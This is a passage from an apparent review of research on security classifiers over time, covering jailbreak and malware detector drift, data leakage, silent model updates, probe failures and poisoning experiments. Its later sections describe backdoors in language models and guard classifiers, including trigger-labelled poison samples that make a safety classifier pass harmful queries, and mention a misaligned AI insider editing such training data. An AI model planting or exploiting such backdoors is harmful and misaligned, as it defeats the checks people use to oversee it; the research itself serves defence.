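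This can work when jailbreaks change gradually. In a simplified model, each jailbreak is a point on a line, and a detector flags anything within two units of a known jailbreak. If jailbreaks move half a unit a week, a fixed detector starts missing them after four weeks. A detector that adds the jailbreaks it catches each week to its list of known ones can keep catching them indefinitely, because each week's jailbreaks are only half a unit from the previous week's. But if the next jailbreaks are five units away, the detector misses them and stores them as harmless examples, and every later retraining reinforces the mistake.

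The method therefore needs slow change and a detector that starts out accurate. Piet and colleagues varied the set-up and measured the false negative rate at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Set-up | No retraining | Own labels | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month of labelled data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of labelled data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
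| One week of labelled data, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week of labelled data, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Smaller model (TinyLlama), one month, weekly | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Only the final layer trained, one month, weekly | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In four of the six set-ups, retraining the detector on its own labels left it worse than leaving it alone. To save computing time, the researchers also tried retraining the main model only on the half of the prompts it was least certain about, and this too left it worse, with a false negative rate of 2.2%. Retraining on correct labels worked in every set-up in the table. An operator who never labels anything by hand would not know which row of the table describes their system.

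The method relies on slow change, which is partly a product of the simulation. About half of the simulated draws follow total votes, which shift slowly, so older popular templates keep appearing. But each template enters the dataset only on the day its votes peaked, so it arrives more abruptly than it did on the website. The false positive rates are also slightly idealised. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 20 harmless prompts, and finding the threshold that produces it takes labelled prompts from the test period, whereas an operator has to set the threshold beforehand. Someone who understood the procedure could also send prompts designed to be mislabelled, which these non-adaptive attackers never did.

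### Attacks of a kind the detector had never met

To test a sudden change, Piet and colleagues used AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that generate jailbreak text automatically and do not appear in the ten months of data. They combined the generated texts with harmful requests to make 2,800 prompts, about three quarters of which got a harmful answer. The self-trained detector, though regularly updated, caught only 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the successful GCG prompts. By comparison, a fixed detector had lost about five percentage points over nine months of gradual change. GCG was already public in 2023, so a detector can miss attacks as old as its training data.

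A separate monitor did much better on these attacks, catching 51% and 79%. It tests a prompt's effect rather than its wording. When the chatbot's answer looks harmful, another language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and the monitor tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak. The monitor needs no training examples, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months.

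The monitor flagged 1% of harmless queries, ten times the rate the researchers had hoped for from their detector. It also works only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer, so it cannot prevent the first one unless the operator holds back every answer. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks but only 81.5% of all attempts. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts to possible new attacks, but they doubt that its verdicts are accurate enough for automatic retraining.

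The monitor's errors differ from the detector's, which makes the two useful together. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed in the replay, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and the monitor caught three quarters of those. Running both cut the false negative rate from 0.2% to 0.1% and raised the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

### Malware and domain names

Malware can change because programmers revise existing families or because new families appear. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Trident*. They trained detectors on Windows files that had appeared by September 2019 and tested them on files from the following 12 months. Their baseline was a set of decision trees that learned from static features, which software can read without running the file, such as its size and the frequency of each byte value. The baseline's F1 score fell from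 0.975 to about 0.91.

In the first test month, the trees missed 3.6% of malware from families in the training data and 50% of malware from new families. In the last month, they missed 15.3% and 27%. New families grew from 3% to 15% of all malware over the same period. Weighting the miss rates by these shares gives an overall false negative rate of 5.2% at the start and 17.1% at the end. Families in the training data account for about four fifths of that increase, so a family's presence there is weak assurance that a detector will recognise next year's variant.

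Saul and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini-3-Pro, to build a more durable detector. They gave it reports from sandboxes, isolated machines that run a suspicious file and record what it does. When they asked Gemini directly for verdicts on 1,000 reports, it caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless files. They therefore had it write detection rules from the 4,307 malicious files in the training month, and kept only the rules that matched no harmless file from that month, about 8,600 of nearly 14,000. They grouped similar rules, then counted a file as harmless if it matched no rule and as malware if it matched more than six groups. Gemini reviewed only the files in between.

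With that second opinion, the rules missed between 3% and 7% of malware from familiar families in every month. The final system takes a majority vote among the decision trees, the rules and Gemini. Its F1 was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the year, and on average it flagged 0.03% of harmless files. In one case, the decision trees rated a program from a family that first appeared in January 2020 as probably harmless, but several rules matched because the program hid files and kept itself on the machine in ways that older families also used.

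*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) splits a program into its functions and converts each into an embedding with a language model, Qwen3-Embedding. It then looks up the most similar functions in a reference collection and flags the program if enough of its functions resemble malicious ones. The collection contains programs from before June 2022, and the test programs date from June 2023 to December 2024. Between the first and last quarters of the test set, AsmRAG's F1 fell from 0.968 to 0.951. The F1 of a decision-tree classifier with EMBER features, a standard set of static features, fell from 0.948 to 0.905.

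The EMBER classifier lost two and a half times as many points as Karbab's system. The difference is smaller when measured by distance from a perfect score, which grew by about 80% for the EMBER classifier and about half for Karbab's system. The test also lacks a baseline from the reference collection's own period, since even the earliest test programs are at least a year newer. On programs from the year in between, which Karbab used to set the thresholds, the system scored 0.960. The most important limitation is that the same 17 families appear in the reference collection and in the test, so the result covers new variants of known families. Karbab acknowledges that malware sharing no logic with the collection would be hard to detect.

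The longest of these replays concerns domain names. Some malware generates thousands of domain names through which it can try to reach its operators, so blocking a few does not cut the connection. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained detectors of these names on data from 2017 to 2019 and tested them on each year from 2020 to 2025. Their own detector is a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It first learned the structure of domain names by filling in hidden characters and restoring scrambled ones.

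The detector's false negative rate rose from 4.0% to 6.7%, and its false positive rate rose from 3.3% to 9.7%. On families absent from the training data, the false negative rate was 14.4%. A replay of malicious names alone would have missed the larger problem, which was the increase in harmless names flagged as malicious.

Lee and colleagues attribute the false alarms to new naming habits among legitimate sites, but part of the apparent ageing may reflect how the lists were compiled. Most of the rise in the false positive rate came between 2023 and 2024, when it went from 4.0% to 8.8%. Over the same period, the cumulative number of malicious families grew from 81 to 148. The harmless names came from two popularity rankings, one of which closed in 2022, and the number collected per year fell from about 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024.

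Lee and colleagues found that yearly updates helped their detector. They compared retraining it from scratch on all past data with a single training pass over the newest year's data that changed only its final layers. The single pass gave the best results in every test year. Both methods need correct labels for the newest names.

### Models newer than the data they are tested on

These results seem to support the claim that language models age more slowly than ordinary detectors. Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *MARD*. In their system, a smaller language model examines an Android app's permissions and traces suspicious code, and Gemini-3-Pro gives the verdict, without special training on malware. Its F1 stayed above 0.84 every year on apps from 2017 to 2021. DroidEvolver, which updates itself with its own labels, caught 78% of malware in 2018 but only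 8% in 2021. A detector that learns continually from selected new labels held an F1 of about 0.90 until 2019 but fell to 0.71 by 2021.

However, Gemini 3's training data run to January 2025, according to Saul and colleagues. The 2021 apps were new to the competing detectors but more than three years old for Gemini, whose training text may include reports about them. The list of Android system functions that Zeng and colleagues used to filter the code also comes from a much later version of Android. The replay orders the apps by date, but Gemini, its most important component, is newer than all of them. We would therefore expect a flat line from 2017 to 2021 whether or not Gemini ages quickly afterwards.

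The same problem affects most of the other comparisons:

| Study | Test period | Ordinary detector, start to end | Proposed system, start to end | Age of the language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2017–2021 | F1 about 0.90 to 0.71 | F1 above 0.84 throughout | Training data to January 2025 |
| Saul and colleagues | October 2019–September 2020 | F1 0.975 to 0.91 | F1 0.975 to 0.975 | Training data to January 2025 |
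| Karbab | June 2023–December 2024 | F1 0.948 to 0.905 | F1 0.968 to 0.951 | Published in 2025 |
| Lee and colleagues | 2020–2025 | False negatives 5.0% to 7.5% | False negatives 4.0% to 6.7% | Training data to 2019 |

The jailbreak detector belongs in the same group as the first three, since Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, after the last jailbreaks had appeared online. The fixed detector was trained on labels from one month, but the underlying model's training text may have included the later templates. If so, 5.5% understates how much a detector that was truly nine months old would have declined.

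Overlap matters less in Karbab's system than in Zeng's and part of Saul's, where Gemini gives verdicts directly. Karbab's embedding model only measures similarity, and the labels come from the old reference collection. The model might be better at placing a function correctly if it is familiar with newer malware, but it could not recall a verdict.

Only the detector of Lee and colleagues was certainly not trained on data from its test period, and its advantage is a lower error rate more than slower ageing. Its false negative rate rose by 2.7 percentage points in five years, compared with 2.6 for Endgame, a 2016 network design and the ordinary detector in the table's last row. The detector of Lee and colleagues is a small transformer trained only on domain names, so its results cannot show whether the broad knowledge of a large model slows ageing. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter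 Llama 3 model on the same task. Its performance hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, but it misclassified about a fifth of both harmful and harmless names, so its stability was of little use.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues measured how much overlap between training and test data can raise a score. They used CodeT5+, a language model for code, to find vulnerable functions in three public datasets, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul. They trained one copy of the model without any test items and others with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test items added to the training data. Leaking 20% raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the leak. Memorisation alone could produce a gain of this size, since a model that gets half of the items right would get 60% right after memorising a random fifth of all the items.

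A gain of 0.08 is larger than the gap of 0.046 between Karbab's system and the EMBER classifier in the final quarter. But the experiment used a much stronger leak than these replays are likely to contain. CodeT5+ made ten training passes over the test items with their correct labels, whereas a general model's training data may have included one web page about a malware family among billions of others. The experiment shows that leakage can matter, but the size of its effect in the malware studies is unknown.

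Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and judged that 47 definitely or probably had data leakage. For 27 of the 47, they had no direct proof and inferred leakage from circumstances, such as a test set being public before the model's training cutoff.

Saul and colleagues checked for leakage. They collected nearly 5,000 malicious files that first appeared in 2026, had a later Gemini model with the same January 2025 cutoff write rules from 4,307 of them, and tested the rules on the other 589. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% that rules alone had caught in the original replay. This is good evidence that Gemini can write useful rules for malware it has never read about. It is weaker evidence about ageing, because the researchers do not report putting the 2026 files in date order, so the rules may have faced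 files no newer than those they came from. In the original replay, the rules had to work for up to a year. If the new test was easier for this reason, it could have hidden some benefit that leakage gave the original results. The check also included no new harmless files, so it could not measure any increase in false alarms.

Better replays are hard to arrange. Saul and colleagues could not find a model that predated their 2019 files and was capable enough for the task, and copyright often prevents researchers from sharing recent harmless programs. The remaining option is to keep a model fixed and test it on files that appear over the following year. With a commercial model, this works only if the provider keeps the model available. Google withdrew access to Gemini-3-Pro-Preview while Saul and colleagues were running their check, so they had to finish it with Gemini 3.1.

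## Comparisons of model versions on the same task

To compare versions of a model, researchers give two versions the same items and count how many verdicts differ, whereas in a replay they keep the detector fixed and change the items. Because the items and their correct labels stay the same, neither input drift nor concept drift can explain a difference. A difference can still arise by chance, because identical requests often get slightly different outputs. One reason is that the provider processes many users' requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch affect the calculation.

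Changing a model, its precision or its prompt can alter a verdict. If a separate classifier reads the model's internal activations, updating the model can also alter the classifier's verdict, even if the classifier is unchanged.

### Three models under the name GPT-4

Evertz and colleagues, whose leakage experiment appeared in the previous section, also repeated a published method for detecting hate speech. The original publication named its model only as "GPT-4". The test items were tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which earlier researchers had labelled as hateful or normal. For each tweet, the model answers a series of questions and then gives a verdict. Evertz and colleagues ran this with three OpenAI models. The percentages they report fit a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful, which gives the counts in the last two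 columns:

| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Hateful tweets missed | Normal tweets flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-0613 | 82.05% | 87.07% | 88.70% | 28 | 19 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41.03% | 95.52% | 77.16% | 92 | 3 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 61.54% | 88.07% | 82.45% | 60 | 13 |

The false negative rate was 18% with the oldest model, 59% with the next and 38% with the newest. Precision was higher with both later models, so an operator who heard only from people whose tweets were wrongly flagged would have thought either one an improvement.

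The later models seem to have applied a narrower definition of hate. The oldest model labelled a tweet insulting an unvaccinated person as hateful, while GPT-4.1 identified the insult but labelled the tweet merely toxic, on the grounds that it did not incite violence or hatred. This reading is defensible, and Evertz and colleagues think a more tailored prompt could probably change it. A security prompt for judging whether a file is "suspicious" has the same weakness, since each model version may apply the word differently. The verdicts don't always change in the same direction. Evertz and colleagues' slides include a sentence calling everyone who puts pineapple on pizza a menace to society. The oldest model labelled it hate, the next one did not, and GPT-4.1 did again.

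The experiment is better evidence about vague reporting than about updates. OpenAI sold gpt-4-0125-preview as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 as another separate product, so a customer who had chosen the oldest model would have received the others only by requesting them. All three models are also old, and their error rates can't be applied to current models.

Another experiment compares successive snapshots of the same product. Evertz and colleagues gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 types of attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts with the November 2023 snapshot and 16.1% with the January 2024 snapshot. GPT-4o's rate fell from 1.0% to 0.1% between the May and August 2024 snapshots. The differences between snapshots of GPT-4, and between those of GPT-4 Turbo, were small enough to be due to chance.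 Keeping a secret is a different task from judging an input, but a guard model also has to resist instructions in the text it reads, and the GPT-3.5 result shows that a newer snapshot can be much worse at this.

### Lower numerical precision

Quantisation is the technical name for storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, as the 8-bit guard described earlier does. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 2-bit number only four. Evertz and colleagues played the same secret-key game with three open models, at several levels of quantisation and from two distributors. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

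| Model and distributor | 2-bit | 3-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 41.0% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 70.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 8.1% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 17.4% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 22.6% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

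CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 became much easier to attack at 2 bits, but lower precision did not always make models more vulnerable. Llama 3.1 resisted attacks better at 8 bits than without quantisation, and Ollama's Llama 2 resisted them best at 2 bits. The distributor sometimes mattered more than the precision. At 8 bits, attacks on CodeLlama succeeded 14% of the time with one distributor's version and 63% with the other's. Llama 2 differed between distributors even without quantisation, so something else in the set-up must have differed too, perhaps the way the software formats the prompt. A description such as "CodeLlama 7B at 8 bits" is therefore not precise enough to predict how a model will behave.

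### Changes behind an unchanged name

Published research usually does not identify models precisely enough for anyone to repeat the work. Of the 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues checked for leakage, 53 (73.6%) had this problem, for instance because they omitted the snapshot or the quantisation level. Another nine had it in part of their method, and none of these 62 papers discussed it. An operator who picks a classifier because of a published error rate often cannot tell which version achieved it. By contrast, when Microsoft updated its Phi-3-mini model under the same name, it published scores for the model before and after the update.

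In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) studied how often hosted models change without notice. They monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by a single provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate, they compared averages over successive windows of 24 requests. They counted a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference for that endpoint.

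They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or nearly one per endpoint per year of observation. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which any company can download and host. They found none on 19 endpoints run by OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years of observation, compared with about six expected at the average rate. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. The other two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

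No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it does not show whether any security judgement would have changed. In laboratory tests it could detect a single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples), which might not affect any verdict. But it costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, so an operator could use it to decide when to run a proper test. It needs probabilities that are returned by only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers, and tests it on live services and deliberately modified models.

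### A classifier that reads another model's activations

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a language model's activations as input. The first stage of Anthropic's system works this way. When developers update the language model, the same text produces different activations, but the probe still applies its old weights to them.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a tiny change in embeddings can ruin a classifier trained on them. They used Qwen models to turn 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings of about 900 or 1,000 numbers each, scaled to a length of 1. They trained a logistic regression classifier on the embeddings of 7,000 comments. Then they altered the embeddings of 2,000 test comments to imitate a model update, without retraining the classifier.

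The paper measures the damage by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Before the change, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.90. At a drift magnitude of 0.02, which the paper equates with a rotation of about one degree, the AUC fell to roughly 0.5. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

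The confidence result is plausible whatever the size of the drift. In logistic regression, confidence depends on how far a score lies from the threshold, so a disturbance that moves a score far onto the wrong side can produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Average confidence is therefore a poor way to detect drift.

The figure of one degree does not fit all of the experiments. In one of them, Sahoo and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every coordinate. An embedding of length 1 with 896 coordinates has a typical coordinate of only about 0.033, so this noise is more than half as large as the numbers it disturbs. The noise vector as a whole is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, which gives

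length of the noise ≈ 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

angle ≈ arctan(0.6) ≈ 31°

When Sahoo and colleagues instead add one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every embedding, the embeddings do turn by about one degree. But a fixed shift should hardly affect the AUC. A linear classifier computes w·z + b, where z is the embedding, w the weights and b a constant. Adding the same vector v to every embedding adds the same number, w·v, to every score, so the comments stay in the same order. They then rescale each embedding to length 1, but if v points in a random direction, this typically changes the embedding by only about a tenth of a percent.

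But they report that the AUC fell to roughly chance under every type of drift, including the fixed shift. The published formulas don't explain this. The program may have drawn a new direction for each comment instead of using one for all, or it may have computed the AUC from final labels rather than scores. With final labels, a shift that pushed every comment to the same side of the threshold would produce an AUC of exactly 0.5. The code is public, so another researcher could check.

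A collapse under the Gaussian noise is easier to believe, and much less surprising, than the claim about one degree, because the noise is a large disturbance. But the paper's explanation for the collapse is too weak. Sahoo and colleagues estimate that the squared signal is 2.8 times the variance of the noise, and call this close to the point where classification fails. If scores in both classes follow bell curves, noise of that size would lower an AUC of 0.85–0.90 only to about 0.80–0.84. The real effect could be larger, because the classifier first divides each coordinate by its spread across the training comments, which magnifies the noise in coordinates that vary little.

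The paper also concludes that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But its two models also differ in size (0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters), so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tuning. All of the drift was simulated. According to an appendix, real updates may behave differently, and the size of real drift is an open question.

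### What actual updates did

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks, such as recognising harmful requests or personal information. Duan then quantised or fine-tuned the models, as operators commonly do, and tested the unchanged probes on them.

Across its variants, quantisation lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of comparisons, and never to below 0.70, the level at which Duan considers a probe unusable. Fine-tuning lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of comparisons, and left 14% of them below 0.70. By contrast, quantisation had large effects in the secret-key game, but those were largest at 2 and 3 bits, and the game measured how a model behaves under attack rather than how well a probe can read it.

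These percentages do not estimate how often the next update will break a probe, because the 2,520 comparisons are far from independent. They come from only two models and 12 modifications, with many combinations of probe and layer for each. Large drops were also much more common on some tasks than others, occurring in 57% of comparisons for probes for personal information and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones resembling them. Duan retrained probes on the updated model in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The model still represented the difference between harmful and harmless items, but along a different direction from the one the old probe used.

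An update can change a classifier's verdicts without changing its AUC. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 2, every harmful one scores 3, and the threshold is 2.5. If an update adds 1 to every score, the AUC is still perfect, but the classifier now flags every harmless prompt. If the update subtracts 1 instead, the classifier misses every harmful one.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found milder versions of both failures in public releases. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the underlying model with its published successor. These were the most extreme cases in each direction:

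| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to instruction-tuned model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% to below 0.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

An operator would soon notice fifteen times as many false alarms, but could more easily mistake an update that misses more harmful items for an improvement. With the earlier traffic of 10,000 items a day, 100 of them harmful, the update from v0.1 to v0.2 would cut daily alerts from about 173 to about 42 and raise the share that are real from 43% to 87%. Analysts would find their work much improved, even though the number of harmful items missed each day would rise from 26 to about 64.

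It is less clear how common such shifts are. Shire and Kim made nine comparisons that started from a base model, nearly all of them with its instruction-tuned version. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight, but most operators would not make so large a model change in a running service. Another nine comparisons covered new releases of chat models and individual steps of their later training. The rate at least doubled in two of these, fell by at least half in one, and changed by less than that in six.

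A changed prompt may have contributed to both doublings among the nine later-stage updates. In one, Llama 3.1 came with a default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text), which Llama 3 did not have. In the other, the new version received its text in a chat format, while the old one received it raw. Shire and Kim could not separate these effects from the change in the model itself. Hardware seems to matter little, since running the same Mistral model on two types of graphics processor changed the false positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value. None of their models had more than 9 billion parameters, so the effect on larger ones remains unmeasured.

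*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives more support for reusing probes. It argues that a measured change in a model's representations does not by itself mean that a probe has stopped working. It studies distilled models, which developers make by training a base model on a stronger model's reasoning. This argument is consistent with the stable AUCs that Shire and Kim found, but an old threshold may not suit the new scores.

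A probe can also be designed to depend less on the exact activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each text by how similar its activations are to those of reference texts, called anchors. If an update rotates all activations together, these similarities stay the same. When the researchers quantised and fine-tuned Qwen models, probes that used one form of this method lost less accuracy than ordinary probes.

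### Fixing a version and testing the next one

Operators can avoid unplanned changes by pinning a version, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of a general name such as "GPT-4". Those who run an open-weight model themselves can keep the files and check their hashes to guarantee that the parameters stay the same. They also have to fix the precision, the prompt, the software that formats the prompt and the threshold, because each can change a verdict.

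Chauvin and colleagues point out that customers who pin a version of a hosted model have no practical way to verify that the endpoint still serves the same model, so they have to trust the provider. Regular monitoring can detect a change but can't restore the old version. Providers also withdraw versions, as Google did with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview during the malware study described earlier.

Pinning does not protect against changes in the items. The jailbreak detector in the previous section became less accurate although nobody had changed it. A pinned model also misses any improvements the provider makes in response to new attacks. The main benefit of pinning is that the operator can choose when to update, and can run the old and new versions on the same items before switching.

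That test should measure both error rates at the threshold in use, since the AUC would have revealed neither of the Mistral failures. Shire and Kim recommend running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many it flags, which requires no new labels. If that rate has changed, the operator can use the same prompts to choose a new threshold. In the nine comparisons that started from a base model, the new thresholds brought the average false positive rate back to within 2% of its target.

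A new threshold does not necessarily restore detection. After the change from the Mistral base model to its instruction-tuned version, the probe with its new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update. To notice such a drop, an operator also needs stored harmful items, and a small set can miss it. If an update causes a classifier to miss an additional 2% of harmful items, a random sample of 50 harmful items has a 36% chance of containing none of the newly missed ones. With 150 items, the chance is about 5%. One or two changed verdicts could still be ordinary variation, so the operator should also run the old version twice and count how many verdicts change between those runs.

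Even a large test covers only the kinds of items in it. A new version can return the same verdict as the old one on every test item and still be worse at recognising an attack that the test doesn't include. The test will also miss a backdoor if none of its items contain the trigger.

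## Experiments that poison the data a classifier learns from

Researchers study the backdoors that such a test would miss by planting poisoned examples in a dataset themselves, training a model on it and comparing the model's errors on items with and without the trigger.

### What the attackers control

The attacker with the least access can only publish text on the web. That text can reach a model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for which developers collect text from millions of websites. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of it would reach the final training data. They examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then inserted comments into stored copies of such pages. Standard extraction software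 kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try to poison about 190,000.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Most of the loss comes from pages without comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need far fewer attempts. But no moderators reviewed the simulated comments, and Common Crawl had already visited every page in the sample, so a real attacker might need more attempts.

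Other attackers have more direct access to a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though how feasible this is has been studied less. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that adopts an outside developer's fine-tuned model because it did well on a benchmark. That developer chose all of the fine-tuning data. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, consider an insider, an employee or a misaligned AI, who can edit a safety classifier's training set.

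### A near-constant number of documents

Souly's team trained 72 models from scratch to find out whether an attacker must poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and learned from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise.

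The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish is easy to measure during pretraining, but a guard model that returned it would give no verdict, and an attacker usually wants a normal-looking "safe". The fine-tuning experiments come closer to that kind of attack. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training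 set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may grow slightly with the amount of training data. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3.5 results implies that a hundredfold increase in data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number needed for 80% success by about 17%, though they warn that other formulas could fit about as well. Training settings mattered much more. The number needed rose from 20 to 90 when they used a sixteenth of the original learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model's parameters. An operator therefore can't treat 250, or any other published count, as a safe limit.

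### What later clean training removes

The training that follows a poisoned document can weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples. In the Llama experiment, they put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

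Examples that contradicted the planted behaviour worked faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo was below 30%. But the researchers had to know what the backdoor did to choose those examples.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive all the later stages that turn a raw model into an agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained them on clean data in three further stages. The backdoor was meant to make the model run a malicious command when the prompt contained a trigger. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, had 32 attempts at each prompt. The command appeared at least once for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was text that can occur in ordinary requests, and for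 10.5% when it was a rare string.

So pretraining backdoors can survive, but this one took far more than 250 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run. A classifier usually judges an email once, so the single-attempt rate would be the fairer comparison, and it can only be lower.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that the success rate with the ordinary trigger rose from 13.1% in a model with 600 million parameters to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted a preference for one company over a rival, with no trigger. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the dose and the later training, any of which could explain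 the conflicting results.

### Backdoors in safety classifiers

Bowers and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about security judgements, because they poisoned guard models. They studied constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules about forbidden content. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to flag queries about biological harm, using training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. To poison these sets, they added 8, 16 or 32 harmful queries that contained a trigger and were labelled "harmless". With 32 poisoned queries, the classifiers passed nearly all harmful queries that contained the trigger, whatever the size of the training set.

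Testers might notice the backdoor because the poisoned classifiers also missed more harmful queries that came with a prompt injection, which the trigger resembled. Their detection of harmful queries without such additions was not clearly worse. This side effect often disappeared when the training set also contained correctly labelled examples of text similar to the trigger. If these examples were ordinary prompt injections, 32 poisoned examples were still enough, but the attacker needed 256 if they were close variants of the trigger, because the classifier had to learn a finer distinction.

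That difference affects how likely a manual review is to find poisoned examples. A random sample of 500 examples from the largest training set has a 39% chance of including at least one poisoned example if there are 32 in the set, and a 98% chance if there are 256. The reviewer would still have to notice that the label was wrong.

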